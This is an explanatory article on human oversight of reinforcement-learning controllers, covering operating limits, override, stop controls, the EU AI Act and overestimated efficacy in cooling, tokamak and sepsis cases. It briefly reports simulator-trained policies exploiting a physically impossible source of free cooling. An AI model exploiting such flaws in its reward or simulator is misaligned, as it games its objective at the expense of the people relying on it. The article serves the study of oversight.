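# Human Oversight and Performance in Applied Reinforcement Learning

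## Reinforcement learning outside games, and the concern about oversight

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns, by trial and error, which actions maximize a numerical reward. It became famous through programs that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen and the score, and through AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found that field applications outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. They include choosing videos to recommend on YouTube, matching drivers to passengers at the ride-hailing company DiDi, and cooling buildings.

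Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. People responsible for a building or a fishery may want to limit, review, approve, override or stop what a policy does. Human oversight refers to the arrangements that let them do this. The concern is that oversight takes away some of the performance that made the policy attractive, and assessing this concern requires knowing where the performance comes from.

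### A cooling plant as an example

Large buildings often use cold water for cooling. Machines called chillers cool the water, pumps send it round the building, and it comes back warmer. Each chiller has a set point, the temperature it should cool the water to. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that colder water makes it easier to keep the rooms comfortable, but the chiller has to work harder.

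The best set point for the water temperature depends on how much cooling the building needs. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, modelled a plant for an office building in Brisbane. Each extra degree of water temperature improved the chiller's efficiency by roughly 3%. But warmer water also required more flow, and pump power rises with about the cube of the flow. Above about 8 °C, the pump was at full speed, the system could no longer keep the air cool enough, and the extra fan power cancelled the savings. The best set point was about 7.75 °C when the building needed less than 250 kW of cooling and about 5.6 °C when it needed more than 400 kW.

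A controller could choose a new value for this set point every five minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version of such a controller that ran on two real sites. The terms used here come from that paper's set-up.

The *state* is what the controller can observe at a given moment: temperatures, flow rates, which machines are on. Luo and colleagues used 50 such readings. The *action* is what it does next. In the simple example that is one number, the set point; their controller chose 12 settings at once, including whether to switch equipment on or off. The *reward* is the number scored at each step, here the energy used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front, so that using less scores higher. (Taken alone, this reward would favour switching the whole plant off. Luo and colleagues therefore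 added operating limits, bounds that people set in advance, to keep the building comfortable and the equipment safe.)

A good reward now can cost more later. Suppose a warmer set point saves 2 kWh over the next five minutes but lets the building heat up, so that the chiller needs 5 kWh extra over the following hour. Judged by the next reward alone, the warmer setting wins. Judged by the *return*, the total reward over time, it loses. Training tries to find the policy with the highest expected return:

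$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step that counts, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over things the controller cannot know, such as the weather. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a kilowatt-hour saved an hour from now counts for about 0.89 of one saved immediately, and one saved a day from now for about 0.06. Luo and colleagues dropped discounting and added up energy over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.

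A *value function* is an estimate of return. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π after that. Action values are more useful for control because they can be used to compare actions directly, such as 6 °C and 7 °C on this afternoon. One common way of learning alternates between estimating Q for the current policy and changing the policy to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

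The same terms apply to problems other than cooling. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) uses them to describe a fishery, where the number of fish is the state, the harvest quota is the action and the actual catch is the reward.

### Learning in a simulator, from records and on the live plant

In a simulator, a controller can try any action quickly and without harming anyone. Zhao and colleagues' simulated plants took between 0.6 and 5 milliseconds to run each hour of operation, so a full year takes less than a minute. But a policy trained in a simulator fits the simulator's errors as well. Whenever one of Zhao and colleagues' models contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, training soon produced a policy that exploited it. Some plants also have no good simulator. Dulac-Arnold,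 Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, count data-centre cooling plants among the systems that are too complex to model properly.

Past records avoid that problem, since they come from the real plant. Learning from them without interacting with the plant is called offline learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from an offline-trained policy in a working data centre. But records show only what the old controller did. If the water always left the chiller at 6.7 °C, they can't show what would have happened at 7.5 °C. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from a fixed rule, and many of the settings in it never changed. Their neural network learned to predict energy use from the state while often ignoring the actions, so it predicted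 well but was useless for choosing between actions.

That leaves learning on the live plant, which requires *exploration*. The controller must sometimes take actions whose results are uncertain, because it will never discover a better action if it always repeats the best one it knows. In a simulator this takes a little computing time. On a live plant every trial applies a real setting to an occupied building, and exploratory actions "do not come for free", as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that trial and error could overheat servers and shut them down, so its controller learned on models built from the data centre's own measurements instead. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) point out that a system learning by trial and error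 has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. They give the example of an energy controller that accidentally cuts the power to a hospital.

Live learning is also slow. Five-minute steps yield around 300 data points a day, but Luo and colleagues report that the facility manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) describes the same problem in data centres, where operators cannot carry out thousands of trial runs when each one represents a year of operation.

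In practice, people mix these approaches. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data the plant had produced so far. This affects oversight, because a policy that a manager examines on Monday will have changed slightly by Friday. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature by a fixed rule, while one that learns also revises the rule, perhaps heating more aggressively once it has data from a winter.

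### The argument for a trade-off

Whittlestone and colleagues were writing about deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered neural network represents the policy. They did not set their argument out in numbered steps, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Learned policies will take over processes, such as managing a building's energy or a city's resources, that consist of many small decisions in quick succession.
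2. People cannot review decisions at that rate.
3. Removing the review brings gains, because the system no longer waits for slow human input. There will therefore be economic pressure to remove it.
4. Less review costs people some of their autonomy, meaning their control over decisions that affect them.
5. So people must trade the gains of removing review against the loss of autonomy.

The first premise is true of some applications and false of others. According to Rawat, DiDi assigns drivers to orders every two seconds, and nobody could approve those assignments one by one. The cooling controller makes 288 decisions a day. In Chapman and colleagues' example, the policy sets a fishery's quota once a year. A committee has plenty of time to debate a yearly decision, so speed is no reason to drop the review.

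The cooling plant is an awkward middle case for the second premise. A person could review one decision every five minutes, but they would have to do it day and night and judge from 50 readings whether 7.2 °C is better than 7.0 °C. The reviewer's time would be expensive, and they might have no basis for a judgement. Whittlestone and colleagues recognise both problems and think that even review after the fact may be impractical in a building like this. However, they show only that checking every decision is impractical. They also discuss arrangements that do not require it, such as thresholds that shut the system down and alert a person, or monitoring with the option to intervene. They leave open whether these provide enough oversight, and whether some systems should stay out of use until something better exists.

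The argument depends mostly on its third premise, for which Whittlestone and colleagues offer a prediction but no measurements. The reported gains from learned policies are often modest. In Rawat's survey, the typical documented improvement over an established method is 1 or 2%. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated plants, the best achievable control beat a well-chosen rule by only 0.2–1.3% when the plant had no tank for storing cold water. With a tank, the difference was about 11%, but the learned policy captured only a small part of it.

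These figures compare a learned policy with an older rule, but testing the premise requires comparing the same policy with and without a person checking it. A policy's gain over the older rule may be unrelated to how much of that gain oversight removes. A policy that saves 10% might lose none of it to a supervisor who steps in twice a year, while one that saves 2% might lose all of it to an operator who rejects every unfamiliar setting. A company could also feel pressure to remove review even where removing it made results worse, because supervisors' salaries show up in a budget and the accidents they prevent do not.

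For the fourth premise, Whittlestone and colleagues take the link between oversight and autonomy from the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines require AI systems to allow for human oversight in order to support human autonomy and decision-making. In their conclusion, they add that safety is also at risk. This complicates the argument, because if less review also means more accidents, then people lose some performance by removing it, and the two sides of the trade-off are no longer separate.

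Chapman and colleagues, citing Whittlestone and colleagues, listed "the trade-offs between oversight and efficacy" among the issues that matter particularly in environmental policy. Their own subject was who gains power and who is accountable when reinforcement learning policies guide environmental decisions. They did not try to measure the trade-off, and could hardly have done so, since by their own account such uses were still mostly proposals. Their wording shifted the question slightly. Whittlestone and colleagues had weighed benefits against autonomy, whose worth is a matter of values, but whether oversight reduces efficacy (how well a policy achieves the result people want in the field) can be tested.

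### The view that oversight improves results

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He traces it to a single ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman puts automation and control on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both, because this raises performance. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case of excessive automation. The aircraft's manual did not describe an automatic flight-control system, and pilots had no training in how to switch it off. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates his framework.

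He allows exceptions for systems such as airbags and pacemakers, which must act too fast for anyone to intervene, and he also warns against excessive human control. So he does not really dispute the second premise for the fastest systems, but he disputes that these systems are typical.

For learned policies, the argument for his view is that people often know things that the reward and the limits leave out. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation but had great difficulty writing down all the relevant rules in advance. Such a manager can catch errors that the written rules miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the ideal as a person who intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, so that the person and the system together outperform either alone. This is hard to achieve, because review raises performance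 only if the errors a person catches would have done more harm than the delays and mistaken corrections do.

Experimental results are mixed on whether human oversight improves performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies of AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, in which systems with a person in the loop did better than fully autonomous ones. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that simple human oversight is hard to scale and that AI often outperforms it.

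The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped where people alone outperformed the AI and hurt where the AI alone did better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

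These averages fit the trade-off argument better than Shneiderman's, but they transfer poorly to a cooling plant. In the newer experiments, people worked with generative AI, which is a different job from supervising a controller, and results varied enormously between experiments. Results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is closer to what Shneiderman recommends than having a person recheck everything. Applying the split in the 2024 analysis also requires knowing whether the person or the AI does better alone, and usually nobody knows that yet for a new policy on a particular plant.

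## What counts as human oversight of a learned policy

A manager can oversee a learned cooling controller by setting a maximum water temperature once, which takes an afternoon, or by approving every set point, which requires colleagues to cover the nights. Both count as human oversight, but they take different amounts of work and catch different problems.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people with an assigned role monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk of harm. An employee who happens to notice a hot office does not count. The framework draws on work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, whose *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines the term more narrowly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person.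 Their definition excludes engineering decisions, whereas the newer one includes redesigning and retraining the system. The wider definition is more useful for learned policies because setting limits before a policy starts is not yet supervision, but those limits may be most of the control that people have over a very fast policy.

### Seven forms of oversight

*Operating limits* are the bounds described earlier, such as a water temperature between 5 and 9 °C. In a *review before use*, people examine the policy, or its results in a simulator or on past records, and decide whether it may run. Under *approval*, the policy only recommends actions, and a person must accept each one before it happens. In *monitoring with override*, the policy acts by itself while a person watches and can replace its chosen action. In *deferral*, the system itself hands a decision to a person. In an *audit*, people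 examine decisions that have already taken effect. A *stop control* takes the policy out of operation.

| Form | What the person must know | How fast they must act | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Which conditions are unacceptable | No hurry, before the policy runs | The range of actions, but not the choice within it |
| Review before use | How the policy will probably behave, including in rare conditions | Days to months, before the policy runs | Whether it runs, and where |
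| Approval | Whether this action beats the alternatives | Within one decision interval | Every action, before it takes effect |
| Monitoring with override | That something is going wrong, and what to do instead | Before the harm becomes irreversible | Single actions, sometimes after they have begun |
| Deferral | Enough about the case to decide it from a standing start | By the deadline of that case | Only the cases the system hands over |
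| Audit | What the policy did, and what would have happened otherwise | Weeks or months later | Future limits and versions, but nothing already done |
| Stop control | That carrying on is worse than the fallback | Before the harm becomes irreversible | Whether the policy continues |

Approval and override look alike on a screen, since in both cases a person sees an action and can refuse it. They differ when the person is absent or distracted and does not respond. A system that requires approval then takes no new action, which reduces performance, whereas a system that only allows override goes ahead with the action, which reduces safety.

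How useful a stop control is depends on what takes over afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* reports that many air-traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. If a plant has no such fallback, its operators will be afraid to use the stop control.

Deferral depends on the system identifying the cases it should not decide alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a way to do this for programs that sort things into categories. The program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the program acts on it. If it has several, a person picks from them, and for some tasks people choose more accurately from this shortlist than from all the options. The weakness is that no person reviews the case when the program produces a single answer and it is wrong.

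Real arrangements usually combine several forms of oversight. Automated insulin delivery, one of the cases in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, does this, although the devices use conventional control algorithms and not learned policies. The pump adjusts background insulin by itself using a sensor's glucose readings, often while the user is asleep. An alarm sounds when the device predicts dangerously high or low glucose, so that the user can override it. At meals, the device recommends a dose for the user to approve or override. The user can also suspend the automation at any time, and a clinician audits the logs and changes the settings about every three months.

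The framework divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they occur. Systemic oversight deals with patterns over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. A fault may be visible in only one layer. For example, if a pump gives slightly too little insulin after every dinner, the error may never trigger an alarm, but it will show up in three months of records.

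### Conditions for effective oversight

Having someone in one of these roles does not guarantee that they reduce any risk. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person's oversight is effective if and only if it meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including which risks are imminent and which action would help.
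- *Self-control*: they can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The list rests on the argument that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and they know which action that is, can carry it out, and want to. Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which meeting the first three conditions also makes the person morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

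Causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button with a broken wire or a committee whose objections everyone ignores by default. Unattractive options still count, such as a button that would halt an entire production line. This standard is generous, because a plant operator who knows what an hour's halt costs may be reluctant to press the button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* is more demanding, since it also considers whether an intervention is feasible given the effort, the money and the risk of intervening wrongly.

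Self-control requires staying attentive as well as being sober and awake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Ordinary incentives can also undermine good intentions. A facility manager whose bonus depends on the energy bill has a reason to leave an office chilly. Accountability can help keep people attentive, but an operator who must file a report after every override may let a bad action through to avoid the trouble of explaining an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on job satisfaction, argues that better jobs make good intentions more likely, but admits that designers cannot prevent bad ones.

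Sterz and colleagues also report the criticism that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, who then end up overseeing them. This criticism would be decisive if an overseer had to be better than the policy at the whole task. But someone who could never choose set points as well as the policy may still notice a failed sensor, and catching that one kind of error can be enough.

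The larger weakness of the four conditions is that they are hard to test. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" vague because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* breaks the conditions into narrower questions about whether the right information is available in time, whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly, and whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to act on it. For a cooling plant, an engineer could answer most of these by simulating a stuck valve and watching what the operators do.

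### How the decision interval limits the choice

Approval works only if a person can take in the situation and decide before the next action is due. Override depends instead on the time between the first visible sign of trouble and irreversible harm, which can be much longer or much shorter than the interval between decisions.

An annual fishing quota leaves time for every form of oversight in the table. Scientists can review the policy for months, a committee can approve the quota, and officials can still change it during the season. But if the policy overestimates how many fish there are, it may take several years of falling catches before anyone is sure. People with plenty of time may therefore still approve a harmful quota because they lack the information to recognize it.

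A policy that recommends a drug dose every hour makes 24 recommendations a day for each patient. A clinician can approve those for one patient, but on a ward of 20 a new recommendation arrives every three minutes on average. The number of decisions per overseer therefore matters as much as the time between decisions for each patient. Whether an override comes in time depends on the drug, since some act within seconds and others over hours.

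If a policy changes a building's cooling set point every five minutes, a person who takes a minute to approve each change would need almost five hours a day. Someone responsible for 50 such buildings would have a new change to approve every six seconds. Override is much easier than approval here because buildings warm up slowly, so a person can usually correct a bad set point after it has taken effect. A reasonable arrangement includes limits for dangerous conditions, a person who responds to alarms, and an audit of the energy bills.

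Plasma control is the extreme case. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator and ran it on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The policy adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two droplets at once.

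People need about a quarter of a second to react to a flashing light, and in that time the policy issues some 2,500 commands. Nobody can approve or override individual commands at that speed, and a system that waited for a person would have lost the plasma before the person could react. An emergency stop has to be automatic too. People still chose the target shapes and defined the conditions that ended a training run, such as excessive coil currents. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it to the learned policy at a preset time. Each experiment was over within seconds, and the researchers could study the records before starting the next one. They oversaw the policy through limits, review and audit, and made their decisions one experiment at a time.

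Later work has improved the method without changing this division of labour. Tracey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reduced errors in the plasma's shape by up to 65% and cut training time by at least two thirds. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to raise the plasma's pressure while keeping the predicted risk of an instability below a threshold. They chose the threshold, so they decided how cautious the controller would be even though they could not check its commands. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a partnership that includes learning control strategies for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth is building.

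How long people have to review a recommendation is partly a design choice. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, point out that air-traffic planners can balance flights and controllers' workloads up to seven days ahead, leaving ample time to review the software's recommendations. They also describe GridOptions, a tool used in an electricity transmission operator's control room, which searches for plans to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and does not use a learned policy. It shows the advantages and drawbacks of several plans to human operators, who choose one and carry it out themselves. This gives them time to think, although a plan made in the morning relies on that morning's weather forecast.

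Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish this arrangement, in which people keep full control, from joint decision-making and from full AI-based control. Under full AI-based control, the operator combines simple automatic functions without looking inside them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues still want people to be able to step in "with the finest granularity of control" if something breaks. That may be sensible for railways and power grids, but no person could do it on a tokamak.

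### An operator who may always override but cannot tell when to

An operator of the cooling controller might see all 50 readings and have full authority to change any set point, yet have no idea whether 7.2 °C is right. This is clearly monitoring with override, but is it effective oversight?

Suppose a fraction *p* of the policy's actions are wrong. Replacing a wrong action gains *G* on average, and replacing a good one (a false override) costs *C*. If the operator overrides wrong actions with probability *H* and good ones with probability *F*, the expected gain per decision is

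$$pHG-(1-p)FC$$

An operator who cannot tell bad actions from good ones overrides both equally often, so *H* = *F* and the gain becomes *F*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*]. If the bracketed term is negative, the operator should never override. If it is positive, they should override every action, which means the plant would be better off without the policy. Having a person choose when to step in doesn't help in either case.

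For example, suppose 2% of actions are wrong, and the benefit of correcting one is ten times the harm of overriding a good action. If that harm counts as one unit, overriding at random loses 0.78 units per override on average. An operator who corrects 80% of the wrong actions and overrides only 5% of the good ones gains about 0.11 units per decision. To break even, the operator must be 4.9 times as likely to override a wrong action as a good one.

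So the operator has causal power but lacks epistemic access to whether the set points waste 3% of the electricity, and oversight of that risk is nominal. The same operator can see that a floor has reached 30 °C or that a pump has stopped, and can act on it, so they provide effective oversight of comfort and of obvious breakdowns. Describing the job as "human oversight of the controller" hides this difference.

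The opposite failure also occurs. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less connected to the crash, and less knowledgeable, than overseers who had a choice. The paper suggests that limited knowledge may matter less when the purpose of oversight is mainly to improve performance. This seems wrong for overrides, because the calculation above concerns only performance, and the gain comes entirely from telling good actions from bad.

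It might help the operator if the screen compared the plant's energy use with what the old rule would have used, or flagged actions unlike any the policy has taken before. If this kind of information doesn't help, it would be more honest to give the operator a stop control with clear criteria, and to rely on limits and audits to oversee the set points.

### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues explain that the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also identify suitable measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

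The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

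Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules cover power and information fairly well, but they don't list willingness to act as a separate requirement. Article 14 requires human confirmation before anyone acts on an output in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must normally verify each match separately. A five-minute cooling controller could therefore comply with monitoring, override and a stop control. An operator who cannot tell when to override would be a problem, because Article 14 also lists detecting anomalies.

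In infrastructure, the duty applies only to safety components. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six infrastructure uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's example of a safety component is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

Most learned policies in these sectors aim to save energy or time. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment of July 2026, a system that serves only non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as one, whatever its purpose. A policy that reduces an office building's cooling bill is therefore probably outside the oversight duty, while one that switches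 power lines is probably inside it if its failure could black out a hospital.

Traffic lights and water pumps are harder to classify. Suppose a learned policy times the signals at a junction, and a separate device prevents crossing roads from having a green light at the same time. A failure of the policy might then cause only queues, so the policy might fall outside the high-risk class. If this reading is right, an operating limit outside the policy can remove the legal duty to have a person oversee the policy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have separate sections on digital infrastructure, road traffic and water supply, and the Commission says its guidelines contain examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

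Of the four policies compared above, the fishing quota matches none of the AI Act's high-risk areas. The tokamak controller is exempt because it serves only scientific research; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the exemption. Dosing software can come under the Act by another route, as a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale.

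None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The infrastructure rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments did not change the text of Article 14.

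If a high-risk system is already in service when its rules take effect, the European Union will apply them only after a significant change in the system's design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This works well enough for a fixed controller. But Luo and colleagues ran a policy that retrained every night, and it is unclear how much learning would count as a significant change in design for such a policy.

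## What counts as efficacy, and how it is overestimated

When someone reports that a learned policy improves performance by 20%, the number could come from any of four measurements:

- *Reward in training* is what the policy scores while it is still learning.
- *Return in a simulator* is what the finished policy scores on a simulated plant, preferably under conditions it has not practised on.
- *Value estimated from past records* is a calculation of how the policy would have done in cases that other people decided.
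- *Results in the field* are the energy bills, room temperatures or deaths that follow when the policy runs.

Only field results show efficacy directly, and they are the hardest to get. The other three measures are substitutes, and each can give a higher estimate than the next.

A policy's reward in training can exceed its return in a simulator because a policy trained thousands of times on the same winter may do worse in a different one. The return in a simulator can exceed the value estimated from records because the policy exploits errors in the simulator, such as the free cooling in Zhao and colleagues' models, that are absent from a real plant's records. That estimate can exceed the field result if something other than the actions the policy would copy caused the good outcomes in the records.

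The first three also usually measure the reward, so they all miss whatever the reward leaves out.

### Estimating a policy's value from past records

Medical researchers cannot try an untested policy on intensive-care patients, and they have no reliable patient simulator. They therefore rely on *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of doctors' past decisions. A common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have.

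If *G*ᵢ is the return for patient *i*, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death, the weight and the estimate are

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat{V}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action in that state, and *b*(a|s) is the probability that doctors took it, which the analyst usually has to estimate from the same records. If the policy is three times as likely as the doctors to take the recorded action, that decision triples the patient's weight. The ratios multiply because the patient's outcome depends on the whole course of treatment. This method is called weighted importance sampling. Dividing by the number of patients instead of the total weight gives an estimate that is right on average, under ideal assumptions, but varies even more from sample to sample.

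Suppose doctors made five yes-or-no decisions for each of 1,000 patients. The policy takes its preferred action 90% of the time, and the doctors took that action 30% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the patient's weight by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

| Decisions that match the policy | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
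|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 243 | 55% |
| 4 | 28 | 11.6 | 36% |
| 3 | 132 | 0.55 | 8% |
| 0 to 2 | 838 | less than 0.03 | 1% |

Two patients out of 1,000 carry more than half of the weight. If the weighted survival rate among the other patients is 60%, the policy's estimated survival rate is 82% if both of the two survive, 55% if one does and 27% if neither does. The estimate is about as precise as an average over six or seven patients, according to a standard formula for effective sample size. With ten decisions instead of five, only about six patients in a million would match the policy at every decision.

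Noise like this can make an estimate too low as easily as too high. It leads to overestimation when researchers compare several policies and report the one that scores highest. If 20 policies were equally good and the errors in their estimates were independent, the highest estimate would exceed that policy's true value by almost two standard errors on average. Errors in estimates from the same patients are not independent, so the real excess is usually smaller.

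A policy's estimated benefit can depend heavily on how researchers design it. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained policies to dose two drugs that raise blood pressure. They estimated the policies' value from intensive-care records, without testing them on patients. The estimated improvement over clinicians ranged from 5% to 39% of the clinicians' average reward, depending on how the researchers represented the doses and which neural network they used.

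Their main estimates average the ratios within each patient's stay instead of multiplying them, which keeps two patients from dominating the result. Zou and colleagues found this reliable and stable. But the average no longer properly corrects for how early decisions change a patient's later condition, so the estimates may be more stable and still wrong.

In a preliminary test with a simpler reward, they used each policy's own value function to compare its recommended actions with the doctors' actions. Every policy scored higher than the doctors, which was inevitable because a policy of this kind picks whichever action its value function rates highest. But one version recommended the second drug, vasopressin, 12% of the time and another 97% of the time, so they can't both be close to the best treatment. The two versions differed only in a training penalty and in how far the first drug's dose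 could change in one step.

### Learned treatment rules for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much to give and when. Patient records therefore contain many different treatments of similar patients, which makes sepsis an obvious target for reinforcement learning.

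The best-known attempt, the AI Clinician of 2018, divides each hospital stay into four-hour blocks and sorts patients into states by their vital signs and laboratory values (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). The 2018 paper reported that the estimated value of the system's recommendations exceeded that of doctors' decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 follow-up by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, supplied further details and maintained that the system had shown how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations.

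Critics were unconvinced, and the title of one critique, cited in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), questions whether the system learns optimal strategies at all. The design gives some grounds for doubt. Its states don't record a patient's history, so two patients with the same readings look identical even if one is recovering and the other has been getting worse for days. Grouping data into four-hour blocks can also hide whether a drug was given before or after blood pressure fell. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* later obtained an estimate similar to the original one, but it also used weighted importance sampling on past records, so its result is stronger evidence that the calculation was right than that the system benefits patients.

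The AI Clinician is now mostly of historical interest, but newer studies depend on the same kind of evidence. The most prominent, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. All had septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, and were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first drug. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if norepinephrine isn't enough, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start it.

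Each hour, the policy decided whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, which tends to rise in the blood during shock. The researchers trained it on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on those of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Compared with doctors, it would also have started vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine.

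Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their doctors' decisions matched the policy's (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group where 40% would otherwise die, that ratio corresponds to about 35% dying, which would be a very large benefit from a simple change of timing.

Some of the checks support the result, which was consistent across three sets of outside records. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tried three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, and found worse odds of death than under doctors' actual decisions, so the method does not make every rule look better than what doctors did.

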